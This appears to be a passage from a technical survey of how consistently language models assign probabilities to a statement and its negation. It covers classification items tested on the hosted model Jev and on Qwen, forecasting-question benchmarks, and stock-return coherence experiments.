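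The evaluator should then report the likely and unlikely events separately. A yes-lean makes the deviation positive in both groups, while an overlooked "not" makes it positive for likely events and negative for unlikely ones. The evaluator can sort the events by the model's answer to an additional positive wording that is left out of the pairs. The symmetrized estimate doesn't work for sorting, because it is 0.5 for every event if the model always overlooks "not".

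## A detailed battery: is it X, is it not X, is it one of the others

The sum of an inverted pair can't show which of its two answers is wrong. Li and colleagues address this by asking more questions about the same text. Each text has exactly one of three possible labels, so the correct answers are related in several ways. Comparing the model's answers shows which kind of question produces probabilities that are too high or too low.

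### Ten questions about each text

The study uses 160 items from two public datasets. In the 100 items from ChaosNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first ("entailment"), conflicts with it ("contradiction"), or might or might not be true ("neutral"). In the 60 items from PubMedQA, the model reads a biomedical research question and passages from a paper, excluding its conclusion, and decides whether the passages support the answer yes, no or maybe. Li and colleagues renamed these labels "affirmative", "negative" and "inconclusive" so that no question would read "Is the label not no?"

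Every question starts by defining the three labels and stating that exactly one applies. X stands for any one of the labels, and Y and Z for the other two.

| Question | Number per item | Coherent answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it true that the label is X?" | 3 | P(X) |
| "Is it true that the label is not X?" | 3 | 1 − P(X) |
| "Is it true that the label is either Y or Z?" | 3 | 1 − P(X) |
| "Which label applies?" | 1 | P(X), P(Y) and P(Z) |

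The "X" and "not X" questions form three inverted pairs per item, or 480 in total. Because the prompt rules out a fourth label, "not X" and "either Y or Z" describe the same event.

The main subject is Jev, which returns probabilities directly. TypeSafe AI announced it on 15 September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), and Li and colleagues tested version 1.13 ten days later. The company does not publish Jev's training data, training reward or architecture, as *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't trace Jev's errors to its design. Li and colleagues sent each question in a separate request and repeated all the requests a few minutes later.

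For comparison, they ran Qwen3.8-27B with step-by-step reasoning turned off. They used the first-token readout for all ten questions and collected verbalized probabilities only for the "X" and "not X" questions.

### How far the pairs miss

In this table, "yes" means a probability above 0.5 and "no" means one below it.

| 480 pairs | Jev | Qwen, first-token | Qwen, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute deviation | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
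| Mean signed deviation | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs that miss by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| "Yes" to both questions | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| "No" to both questions | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Same-side rate | 6.7% | 41.7% | 11.9% |

Jev has the smallest mean absolute deviation. Qwen's verbalized probabilities are off by more than 0.1 less often, but when they are, the deviation is much larger. This is probably because Qwen mostly wrote 0.95 or 0.05, and two such answers are either exactly consistent or both near the same end of the scale, which produces a large deviation.

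Qwen's two readouts err in opposite directions on the same pairs. With the first-token readout, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 pairs. With verbalized probabilities, its most common contradiction was to accept both. An evaluator would have described Qwen as leaning strongly towards "no" if they used only the first readout, or slightly towards "yes" if they used only the second. The choice of readout also affects the comparison with Jev, whose mean absolute deviation is less than a quarter of Qwen's with the first-token readout but about half with verbalized probabilities.

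Random variation explains little of this. When Li and colleagues repeated a request to Jev, the answer changed by 0.012 on average, and 39.1% of answers did not change. That gives a noise floor of 0.013, about a fifth of Jev's mean absolute deviation. Qwen's first-token readout had a noise floor of 0.006, measured on 20 of the items.

### Using three labels to locate the error

Suppose a model's estimates for the three labels are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They sum to one, so their average is 1/3. The probabilities that each label does not apply are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, which sum to two, so their average is 2/3. These averages would be the same for 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, or for any other coherent estimates, even if the model had misunderstood the text.

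This gives the evaluator a fixed target for each kind of question. In the earlier decomposition of an answer, e was the model's error about the event, and b and b′ were the errors from the wording of the two questions or from the readout. If the model's underlying estimates are coherent, e averages to zero over the three labels, because too much probability for one label means too little for the others. The evaluator can therefore find the average b by subtracting 1/3 from the average answer to the "X" questions, and the average b′ by subtracting 2/3 from the average answer to the "not X" questions, whereas a single pair gives only the sum b + b′.

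| Average answer minus target | "X" (target 1/3) | "Not X" (target 2/3) | "Either Y or Z" (target 2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | +0.047 | +0.007 | −0.043 |
| Qwen, first-token | −0.095 | −0.169 | −0.232 |
| Qwen, verbalized | +0.009 | +0.046 | not asked |

Jev gives single labels too much probability, averaging 0.380 for statements that are true one time in three. The first two columns add up to its signed deviation on pairs, 0.047 + 0.007 = +0.054, so nearly all of its lean toward yes comes from the question without "not".

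When someone asks Jev about all three labels separately, the same excess of 0.047 counts three times. This adds 0.14, so the three probabilities sum to 1.14 on average. The sum exceeds one on 159 of the 160 items. Support theory explains a similar pattern in people, whose probabilities sum to about one for two possibilities and more than one for three. In Jev's case, both results follow from one bias of about five percentage points.

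Qwen's first-token readout gives too little probability to all three kinds of statement. Its probabilities for the three labels sum to 0.71 on average, and to less than one on 132 items.

Jev and Qwen's verbalized probabilities have the same signed deviation, +0.054. In the table, Jev's comes from the "X" questions and Qwen's mostly from the "not X" questions, but Qwen's pattern differs between the datasets. On the sentence pairs, Qwen's written answers were 0.030 too low for "X" and 0.056 too high for "not X". On the biomedical questions, they were 0.072 too high for "X" and 0.029 too high for "not X", so most of the excess came from the "X" questions. Jev's average error on "not X" is small because its errors of +0.029 on the sentence pairs and −0.029 on the biomedical questions offset each other. Its excess on "X" is similar on both datasets, at 0.045 and 0.050.

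Li and colleagues added this breakdown after their main analysis and label it exploratory, so it needs confirmation on new items. A calibration check could also have found Jev's excess, but only if it had an answer key and used the "X" questions. A check on the answers to "Which label applies?" would have missed the excess, because Jev's probabilities for that question always sum to one.

### "Not X" and "either Y or Z"

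Replacing "not X" with "either Y or Z" removes the word "not" but doesn't improve Qwen's low first-token sums. Answers that should average 0.667 average 0.498 for "not X" and 0.435 for "either Y or Z". When each is paired with "X", the mean absolute deviation increases from 0.293 with "not X" to 0.343 with "either Y or Z". Overlooking "not" can't explain the errors on "either Y or Z", so the main problem must be how this readout handles statements that cover every label except one.

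For the label "affirmative", however, "not X" received even less probability than "either Y or Z", so the negation may matter for that label. Qwen also put less than 0.8 of its weight on "yes" and "no" in 29.8% of the "either Y or Z" questions, compared with 1.5% of the others, perhaps because it was about to name one of the two labels. Without those answers, the deviation for "X" and "either Y or Z" falls to 0.278. The wording without "not" may therefore be no worse than the negation, but it still doesn't solve the problem.

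For Jev, the wording without "not" works only slightly better. The probabilities of "X" and "either Y or Z" miss a sum of 1 by 0.054 on average, compared with 0.064 for "X" and "not X". Their average sum is 1.004, but only because two opposite errors, +0.047 and −0.043, nearly cancel.

Both systems give "either Y or Z" less probability than "not X", by 0.050 for Jev and 0.063 for Qwen's first-token readout. Support theory predicts the reverse, since naming the alternatives should bring more evidence for them to mind.

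A pull of every answer towards one half, as in the noise models of human judgment, fits part of Jev's pattern. It would raise answers that should average 1/3 and lower answers that should average 2/3 by the same amount, which is close to what happens with "X" and "either Y or Z". But it would also lower the answers to "not X", and those are slightly too high. A uniform pull strong enough to produce a sum of 1.14 would also keep Jev's average answers within 0.36 of one half. Jev's answers were 0.337 from one half on average, even counting the texts it was unsure about, so some must have been well beyond that limit.

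### Other explanations for Jev's lead

Jev might look more coherent than Qwen only because its answers are more extreme, which leaves less room for deviation, or because Qwen had trouble with double negatives such as "not contradiction". Li and colleagues repeated the comparison, controlling for each factor.

| Comparison | Pairs | Jev | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, Qwen's first-token readout | 480 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
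| Only pairs where the two answers to "X" are within 0.10 | 253 | 0.028 | 0.257 |
| Without "contradiction" and "negative" | 320 | 0.057 | 0.385 |
| Average of Jev's two runs | 480 | 0.063 | 0.293 |
| Qwen's verbalized probabilities | 480 | 0.064 | 0.122 |

On pairs where both systems gave "X" a similar probability, Jev's lead is as large as in the full set, so it doesn't come from more extreme answers. Qwen scores worse when the double negatives are removed, because those were its best pairs. Its mean absolute deviation was 0.105 for "contradiction" and 0.477 for "entailment". For "entailment", it gave the label an average probability of 0.11 and the negation 0.42, which sum to only 0.53.

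The systems also fail on different pairs. Jev's deviation averages 0.142 where its answer to "X" is within 0.2 of one half (the uncertain group), but 0.018 where the answer is at least 0.4 away from one half (the confident group). Of the 31 pairs in which Jev answered "yes" twice, 22 are in the uncertain group. Jev's deviations also shrink with confidence on the logit scale, so the limited room near 0 and 1 isn't the only reason for the difference. Qwen's first-token deviation hardly depends on its confidence, averaging 0.296 in the uncertain group and 0.272 in the confident one. In many of the confident pairs, Qwen gave "X" a probability near zero and still gave "not X" much less than one. Unlike Qwen's confident first-token answers, Jev's confident answers are therefore likely to be consistent with its answers to "not X".

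Qwen and Jev also differ in how their deviations relate to human disagreement. Each ChaosNLI item has labels from 100 people, and Qwen's deviations tend to be larger on items where these people disagreed more (a correlation of 0.45). For Jev, the correlation is 0.08, which is too weak to distinguish from zero.

In the "X" questions, Jev gave the dataset's label the highest probability on 63.8% of items, compared with 56.3% for Qwen's first-token readout. Jev therefore didn't get its better sums by giving the same answers to every text.

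These controls support only the narrow conclusion that Jev's pairs are closer to complementary than Qwen's on these items, under either readout. Qwen is a single mid-sized model and answered without reasoning first, so larger or reasoning models may do better. All the items are in English, and they are publicly available, so either system may have seen them in training. Nineteen of the biomedical items belong to a public benchmark on which TypeSafe may have tuned Jev, but the difference between the systems was about the same on those items as on the other biomedical ones.

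### One label, two formats

Jev's probability for a label also changes with the type of question. It differs by 0.091 on average between "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Which label applies?" For Qwen's first-token readout, the difference is 0.131.

Rescaling the three yes/no answers so that they sum to one reduces Qwen's average difference to 0.085 but leaves Jev's at 0.096. The rescaled numbers are coherent with each other, but they still differ from the answers to the multiple-choice question.

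According to Li and colleagues, TypeSafe warns users in its documentation that separately asked questions need not satisfy such identities. It explains that a multiple-choice answer is relative to the listed options, while a yes/no answer is absolute, and it advises against using a threshold tuned on one format with another. The warning doesn't justify the mismatches in this study, because every prompt defined the same three labels and said that exactly one applied, so questions in both formats were about the same probabilities.

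The multiple-choice question seems to work better than separate yes/no questions for choosing among known options. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) compared asking Jev the multiple-choice question with asking it a yes/no question about each option and taking the option with the highest answer. Jev was right 85.4% of the time with the multiple-choice question and 78.5% with the separate questions, even when ties in the latter got full credit.

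Putting the questions in one request doesn't make Jev's answers more consistent. Li and colleagues sent all ten questions about an item at once, in shuffled order, and the mean absolute deviation stayed at 0.064. The answers changed by 0.0116 on average, about as much as when they repeated a request. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* found that adding up to 128 extra questions to a request changed Jev's average answer by less than 0.0006. Jev seems to answer each question independently of the others in the request, whereas GPT-5 had near-perfect pair sums on the election questions when its earlier answers were in the prompt.

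### Rewording and other audits of Jev

The study uses only one wording for each kind of question. It doesn't test a second neutral version of "Is it true that the label is X?", so it is unclear whether Jev's excess of 0.047 would be the same with "Does the label X apply?" It also has no paraphrase baseline to show how much ordinary rewording changes the answers.

"Not X" and "either Y or Z" describe the same event, so comparing the answers to them is the closest substitute for a test of ordinary rewording. This change of wording moves Jev's answer by 0.060 on average, while switching from "X" to its opposite moves the implied probability by 0.064 or 0.054, depending on the wording of the opposite. Li and colleagues acknowledge that part of Jev's deviation may therefore be sensitivity to wording in general. Qwen's first-token readout moves by 0.106 when the wording of the opposite changes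 and by 0.293 or 0.343 when the question switches to the opposite, so Qwen's problem is much more specific to inversion. But "either Y or Z" names two labels that "not X" leaves out, so it isn't a neutral paraphrase, and ordinary rewording might have a smaller effect.

The independent audit *jev-orderby-bench* did compare negation with paraphrase. It is one of several that programmers published on GitHub within days of Jev's release, and Li and colleagues summarize the results. In a topic classification task, negated pairs missed by only 0.016, no more than paraphrases did. Topics are often easy to recognize, so Jev may have been confident about most of these texts. If so, the figure agrees well with the 0.018 Li and colleagues found for Jev's most confident answers.

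Two other audits on GitHub found larger errors. *jev-calibration-audit* reports complementary answers with sums ranging from 0.71 to 1.42, and an average difference of 0.125 between yes/no answers and two-option choices. *Jevify* tested 4,749 families of related questions and calculated how much money a bettor could be sure of winning from the answers. The guaranteed winnings were 0.081 for Jev and between 0.141 and 0.205 for open language models without special training. These amounts cover whole families of questions, so they can't be compared directly with the deviation of a pair, but Jev does better than the open models here too.

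Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, checked 48 examples in which Jev chose between two verdicts. They asked "is it A?" and "is it B?" instead of using "not". The sum of the two probabilities differed from one by 0.045 on average, and the yes/no and multiple-choice answers differed by 0.055. Rewording the instructions changed 4 of 48 decisions, while 96 repeated requests changed none, which is further evidence that wording affects Jev more than random variation does.

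In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a test of when models decide to act, Jev's probabilities for a statement and its reversal summed to 1.01 on average. This suggests that Jev had little overall tendency to set both probabilities too high or too low on that task, but individual pairs could still have summed to well above or below 1.

In *Cross-Primitive Consistency in Jev*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three related models called JevK5. They used the models' weights, which TypeSafe doesn't provide for its hosted version. For each of 6,000 responses, they asked whether it contained made-up content and, separately, whether it was factually correct. The mean absolute deviation was 0.186 for the smallest model, 0.136 for the middle one and 0.089 for the largest. Some of this deviation may come from the questions, because a factually correct response can still contain a detail that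 its source doesn't support.

Liu and colleagues also found that wrong decisions tended to have larger deviations. In a random pair of one wrong and one right decision, the wrong one had the larger deviation about 91% of the time. This is partly a matter of logic, since a model that answers yes both when asked whether a response contains made-up content and when asked whether it is factually correct must be wrong once, provided the two questions are true opposites. Even so, a user without an answer key could use large deviations to choose which answers to check.

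## Forecasting questions whose answers are not yet known

Li and colleagues could also grade the answers because their texts already had labels, but questions about the future have no labels yet. In two studies, overlapping teams gave language models inverted pairs of forecasting questions. In the later study, the team also examined whether models that do better on the pairs make better forecasts.

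### The first checks, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Fluri and colleagues drew 175 inverted pairs from Autocast, a dataset of forecasting questions. They left out questions whose outcomes would become official before 2025, in case the models had seen the answers in training. In one pair, the first question is whether any person cryopreserved for more than a year will be resuscitated or emulated before 2200, and the second is whether no such person will be. Replacing "any person" with "no person" makes the two events exact complements without using the word "not".

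The team prompted the models to reason before answering and gave them a worked example, which weighs the arguments about whether China's carbon emissions will peak before 2030 and ends with a probability of 0.9. They asked each question three times at temperature 0, at which OpenAI's models' answers still vary slightly, or six times at temperature 0.5, and used the median answer. If three replies are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.80, the median is 0.15, so one misreading has little effect, but the median doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes in most replies.

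The pairs were compared with three other checks, and a violation was called strong if its score exceeded 0.2. These are the results at temperature 0.

| Check | What the score measures | GPT-3.5: strong violations | GPT-3.5: mean score | GPT-4: strong violations | GPT-4: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Absolute deviation of an inverted pair | 52.6% | 0.34 | 10.9% | 0.10 |
| Paraphrasing | Largest difference among four wordings | 30.8% | 0.21 | 12.5% | 0.13 |
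| Monotonicity | Wrong order among forecasts for five successive dates, such as a sprint record that gets slower | 42.0% | 0.23 | 16.0% | 0.11 |
| Bayes' rule | Square root of the gap between P(A given B) × P(B) and P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 0.28 | 58.8% | 0.25 |

Many of GPT-3.5's largest deviations occurred because it missed the word "not", took the question for its opposite, or reasoned correctly but then gave the probability of the original event. Each mistake led it to give similar probabilities for both questions. GPT-4 did not have this problem on these questions, which explains much of its lead.

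The four scores are not on the same scale. The paraphrasing score is the largest gap among four answers, while the negation score is the gap between two. If the answers vary in a roughly normal way, the largest gap among four is on average about 1.8 times the gap between two. GPT-4's paraphrasing score of 0.13 is then equivalent to about 0.07 for two wordings, which is less than its negation score of 0.10, although the unadjusted scores make it seem better at negation. The Bayes' rule score uses a square root, which makes the results look worse, since a gap of 0.04 between the two products gives a score of 0.2.

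Random variation accounts for little of GPT-3.5's inconsistency. When Fluri and colleagues asked it the same question four times instead of asking four paraphrases, the share of strong violations fell from about 30% to 6%. They did not run this control for negation, but the share of strong violations for negation was 52.6%, far above either figure.

All these numbers are now history. They describe model versions from March 2023, and GPT-3.5's trouble with "not" says little about current forecasting systems.

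### Writing the opposite question automatically

Paleka and colleagues built a pipeline that automatically pairs forecasting questions with their opposites. They presented their study at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

The team collected more than 500 base questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets, all resolving between May and mid-August 2024, and 242 of them passed a quality check by GPT-4o. They also had language models write base questions from news articles published in July and August 2024, and used 1,000 of these to study accuracy. Every event took place after the tested models' training data ended.

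A question written from a news article usually resolves to "yes", because newspapers mostly report things that happen. To reduce this imbalance, GPT-4o wrote variants with a different company or place. For example, it turned a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China into one about a Ford upgrade in the United States. Perplexity, an AI search service, looked up the outcomes and had an error rate below 5% in the team's tests.

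GPT-4o then wrote the opposite of each base question. This is harder than adding "not" to the title, because each question also has a body with detailed rules for resolving it. One published example asks whether Russia will launch a crewed mission to the Moon before 2030. Its rules resolve it to "no" if the outcome is ambiguous or public information is lacking, so the opposite question must resolve to "yes" in that case. If GPT-4o copied the rule unchanged, both questions would resolve to "no" when the outcome was unclear, and a forecaster who saw a 5% chance of an unclear outcome should give probabilities that sum to 0.95.

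Base questions can also contain faults. In another published example, the title asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars "before 2030", but the body accepts a landing up to 31 December 2030. Even a perfectly written opposite would contain the same conflict. A model could follow the title in one session and the body in the other, so its answers would concern different periods.

A simpler method would be to show the original question and body and ask for the probability that it resolves to "no", which would guarantee an exact complement. Paleka and colleagues avoided this kind of format for their derived questions because unnatural wording might change how models behave. Their approach keeps the framing of both questions similar, but the rewritten rules can contain errors.

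To catch these errors, another model call compared the two questions and rejected the pair if the second set of rules was not a true negation of the first. GPT-4o did both the writing and the checking, so the check could miss some errors. But a few faulty pairs would not change the results much. If 5% of the pairs were faulty and all of those failed, a measured failure rate of 58% would mean that about 56% of the sound pairs failed.

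The tested model then received each question separately, with its title, body and dates. In the basic version, it had to reply with only a probability. In the reasoning version, it first wrote its reasoning, and GPT-4o mini extracted the probability from the reply. The models could not search for news. Most models answered 200 pairs from the platforms and 300 from the news set, plus the same number of items for each of nine other checks.

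### How often the pairs fail

A pair fails if its logarithmic measure, the guaranteed profit of a trader who corrects the two prices, is at least 0.01. An absolute deviation of 0.10 reaches this threshold when the probabilities are near 0.5. About 0.06 is enough near 0.1 or 0.9, and about 0.03 is enough near 0.02 or 0.98. This test is much stricter than Fluri and colleagues' limit of 0.2, so a higher failure rate here does not mean that models got worse after 2023.

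The table gives the share of items that failed each check. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model trained to reason before it answers, received the reasoning prompt. GPT-4o mini gave only a number.

| Check | o1-mini, platform questions | o1-mini, news questions | GPT-4o mini, news questions | GPT-4o, questions for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and not A sum to one | 58% | 52% | 43% | 49% |
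| Two wordings of A get the same answer | 56% | 53% | 27% | 37% |
| If A implies B, A is no more probable than B | 27% | 18% | 10% | 7% |
| "A and B" lies within its possible range | 24% | 23% | 20% | 23% |
| "A or B" lies within its possible range | 48% | 48% | 13% | 36% |
| A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 65% | 57% | 38% | 46% |
| "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 60% | 63% | 75% | 58% |
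| A times "B given A" equals "A and B" | 41% | 66% | 88% | 66% |
| The same product rule for three events | 30% | 54% | 85% | 65% |
| A equals the weighted average of "A given B" and "A given not B" | 47% | 45% | 27% | 35% |

About half of the inverted pairs fail, a rate in the upper or middle part of each column. The checks with the lowest failure rates mostly accept a range of answers. For example, if a model gives A a probability of 0.3 and A implies B, any probability for B of 0.3 or more passes. The two probabilities in an inverted pair must sum to 1, within the small tolerance.

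The second row is a useful baseline for the first because Paleka and colleagues score paraphrased and inverted pairs with the same formula, after converting the answer n to the opposite question into the estimate 1 − n. o1-mini failed both kinds of pair at almost the same rate, so its failures on inverted pairs give little sign of a special problem with negation. GPT-4o mini failed 43% of inverted pairs and 27% of paraphrases, and its average logarithmic measure was 0.036 for inverted pairs and 0.013 for paraphrases. For GPT-4o, the averages were 0.033 and 0.014. The inversion itself seems to affect the estimates of both GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

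Part of the failure rate may still be random variation. Unlike Fluri and colleagues' procedure, the pipeline does not take the median of repeated answers. For a coherent model with probabilities near one half, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.09 in each answer would make 43% of pairs fail. Paleka and colleagues left measuring each forecaster's own variability to future work. Neither of their measures has a sign, so the scores don't show whether the models leaned towards "yes" or "no".

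On the news questions, o1-mini, which reasons before answering, did worse than GPT-4o mini, which wrote no reasoning. Its average measure was 0.08, more than twice GPT-4o mini's. But these are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

The reasoning prompt also contains a mistake. Its instruction to give a high probability if "yes" is likely is correct, but it is followed by an instruction to give a low probability if "no" is *unlikely*. The two contradict each other whenever the event is probable. Models may have ignored the second instruction, but any that followed it on some questions would have produced large deviations. The basic prompt doesn't contain this sentence.

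### Whether consistent models forecast better

The outcomes of the platform and news questions were already known, so Paleka and colleagues could compare consistency with accuracy. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting an outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. In the following table, a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

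| Check | Platform questions, logarithmic | Platform questions, frequentist | News questions, logarithmic | News questions, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pairs | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrases | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Range of "A and B" | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Product rule for two events | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Product rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
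| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Forecasters whose probabilities for opposite questions summed closer to 1 tended to be more accurate on the platform questions, but on the news questions this relation disappeared or reversed slightly. How well forecasters followed the product rules, which involve conditional probabilities, was strongly related to accuracy on both sets.

A forecaster can pass the test of inverted pairs without knowing anything about the world, either by answering 0.5 to everything or by recognizing that the second question is the opposite of the first and subtracting its first answer from 1. The product rule is harder to satisfy by accident. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 fails it, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. To pass with informative answers, a model has to judge how one event affects another and keep that judgment consistent across three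 questions, which probably takes some of the same abilities as forecasting. A model that passes may still be inaccurate, because it can reason consistently from false assumptions.

The scoring may also contribute to the reversal on the news questions. Both measures penalize the same absolute deviation more heavily near 0 or 1 than near one half. An accurate forecaster can give many answers close to 0 or 1, and so can score worse than a vaguer forecaster who stays near one half, even when their deviations are the same size.

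There are too few forecasters to settle this. The plots that Paleka and colleagues published show 14 forecasters for the platform questions and 12 for the news questions. With 14, the usual approximation gives a correlation of 0.60 a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.86. With 12, a correlation of −0.36 has an interval of −0.77 to 0.27, so the reversal could easily be due to chance. The product rule's correlation of 0.92 has an interval of 0.76 to 0.97.

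Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume the forecasters are independent. The 14 forecasters are combinations of eight models and two prompts. GPT-4o appears three times, as two releases with the basic prompt and one of those releases again with the reasoning prompt. The product rule's 0.92 is also the highest of 40 correlations for the individual checks, so it may partly reflect luck.

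Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, such as the smallest Llama model with the basic prompt, because including a model that is bad at everything would raise the correlation and make their case look stronger. The exclusion also makes the correlation less useful for judging a new forecaster before outcomes are known, since a user can't tell whether that forecaster would have passed the filter. A consistent forecaster could still be worse than chance.

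The correlations might arise only because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, the team also correlated the Brier score with the error rate on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. This correlation was 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions, so on the platform questions inverted pairs predicted accuracy only slightly better than a general knowledge test.

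These figures allow a rough estimate of how much consistency adds to MMLU. A *partial correlation* is the correlation that remains between two quantities after removing what each shares with a third. If r is a check's correlation with the Brier score, m is MMLU's, and r is larger than m, the partial correlation between the check and the Brier score cannot be lower than

√((r² − m²) / (1 − m²))

whatever the correlation between the check and MMLU. On the platform questions, using the logarithmic measure, this minimum is 0.88 for the product rule but only 0.29 for inverted pairs. General capability, as far as MMLU measures it, therefore can't account for the product rule's result, but it could account for much of the pairs' result. The estimate inherits the uncertainty of the small sample, and some of the MMLU scores are for approximate matches to the tested models.

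The Brier score has its own confounding factor, the date a model's training data ends. A stronger model with an earlier cutoff may forecast worse than a weaker model with more recent knowledge, which would weaken the correlation between the Brier score and any measure of ability.

These correlations compare whole forecasters, so they don't show that a model's forecast is worse on the questions where its answers to the opposite pair are inconsistent. Paleka and colleagues outline a way to study this by generating related questions from each base question, then comparing the consistency of the model's answers with its Brier score on the base question. They describe this work as preliminary.

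The correlation also does not imply that making a model more consistent will improve its forecasts. When the team corrected GPT-4o mini's answers to make them consistent within each pair, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

### A set of questions for 2028

The same pipeline produced a set of questions that could not all be graded for more than three years. GPT-4o wrote questions as of 1 October 2024 about events before or during 2028, and 900 passed verification. One is whether Switzerland will hold a national referendum on joining the European Union before January 2028, and another is whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three consecutive years. The team turned the questions into 3,000 consistency checks, 300 of each kind.

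They tested only GPT-4o with the reasoning prompt on this set, and 49% of its inverted pairs failed. That rate is within the range of the short-term results, but both the model and the questions differ, so the comparison doesn't show whether a longer horizon makes pairs more or less consistent.

Ordinary benchmarks lose their value when the answers leak into training data. The answers to these forecasting questions were not yet known when the questions were published, so accidentally training a model on the questions would not automatically invalidate its scores. A developer could still train a model to give consistent answers to these particular pairs, so Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping part of any future set secret.

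A model with later training data may also know that some of the events in the questions have already happened or become nearly impossible. It can then answer those questions confidently, which leaves less room for a large deviation. A better score in 2026 than in 2024 could therefore come from newer information alone. A fair comparison needs models with similar training dates or questions that remain equally open.

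### Newer forecasting systems

The failure rates from these two studies don't apply to current systems, which are several model generations newer. Recent evidence about what has changed is mixed and mostly indirect.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) introduces Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark, and reports excellent consistency for most of the models it tested. The benchmark uses events with several listed outcomes, such as the teams that could win a basketball championship. One of its scores measures whether the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility sum to about one. A model that assigns these probabilities together can adjust them to reach that sum. This may also explain GPT-5's nearly perfect sums on the election questions, where its earlier answers were still in the prompt. A model can't make this adjustment when the two questions in an inverted pair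 are asked in separate sessions.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) still describes incoherence as the normal result when forecasting systems ask a language model about each event independently. Its example is a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Any win by at least five points is also a win by at least one, so it can't be more probable. This constructed example illustrates a different rule, and it gives no failure rate for inverted pairs. But the cause the paper identifies applies to inverted pairs too, since nothing in such a system connects the separate answers.

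Li and colleagues' results from September 2026 fit this explanation. Qwen3.8-27B's written probabilities summed to less than 0.9 or more than 1.1 in 11.9% of pairs. That rate is well below those for o1-mini and GPT-4o, but it comes from classification questions instead of forecasts. Negation therefore still causes failures in at least one recent model, but how often it does so in the best current forecasters is uncertain. The weak link between pair sums and skill is less likely to be out of date, because a newer model can also produce the second probability by subtracting the first from one, even if it has no information about the event.

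Testing a modern forecasting system also requires more care with the prompt, which may include news reports, an earlier forecast or other forecasters' predictions. In simulations where a model revises its opinion after seeing its peers' opinions, *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) reverses the claim, replaces each peer's probability r with 1 − r and keeps the peers in the same order. A forecasting test needs the same adjustment. If the first prompt says that a prediction market gives a bill a 30% chance of passing, the second should say that the market gives it a 70% chance of not passing. If the second prompt says only "market estimate: 30%", the model may take this as the probability that the bill fails, and its two answers will then be inconsistent because the prompts gave it conflicting information.

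## Experiments that change how the answer is obtained

A model's answer can change with the wording of the question, but also with the rest of the prompt, the other questions in the session, the number of repetitions and the readout. Several experiments from 2026 hold the events fixed and vary these other conditions.

### Fourteen questions about one stock return

Andrews and Sarkar gave models a stock's last 60 daily returns, without naming the company, and asked about the next day's return. They expressed each return in units of the stock's standard deviation over those 60 days and divided the scale into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more. Selecting one, two or three of these ranges gives 14 possible events, which form seven complementary pairs, such as "the return falls below −1" and "the return does not fall below −1".

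Each question went to a separate session, to imitate users who each ask one thing and share no context. The sample has 100 stock-days, two stocks on each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025. All the dates are later than the release of GPT-OSS-120B, the open-weight model that Andrews and Sarkar used for most of their experiments, so the model can't have learned the outcomes in training.

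Their score, the guaranteed profit per unit of total stake, covers every relation among the 14 events, not just those within pairs. The probabilities of the four ranges determine all the others and must sum to one, so a coherent forecaster can choose only three numbers freely. The 14 answers must therefore satisfy 11 independent equations. Seven come from complementarity, and the other four involve sums across pairs.

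In one published example, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third but fall short by 0.033. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each half and sells a third of a ticket on the whole range gains 0.011 whatever the return is. This conflict could remain even if all seven complementary pairs summed to exactly one.

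### Fifteen models

The average guaranteed profit was 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. These figures also limit the average absolute deviation of the inverted pairs, because half of a pair's deviation can't exceed the guaranteed profit from all 14 events. The limit is 0.004 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.40 for Mistral Small 3.2, though it is unclear how much of Mistral Small 3.2's incoherence came from pairs.

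Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, but the order of the models by Brier score was nearly the same as their order by profit (rank correlation 0.91). This correlation is based on 15 models and one kind of question, and several of the models may have seen the outcomes in training.

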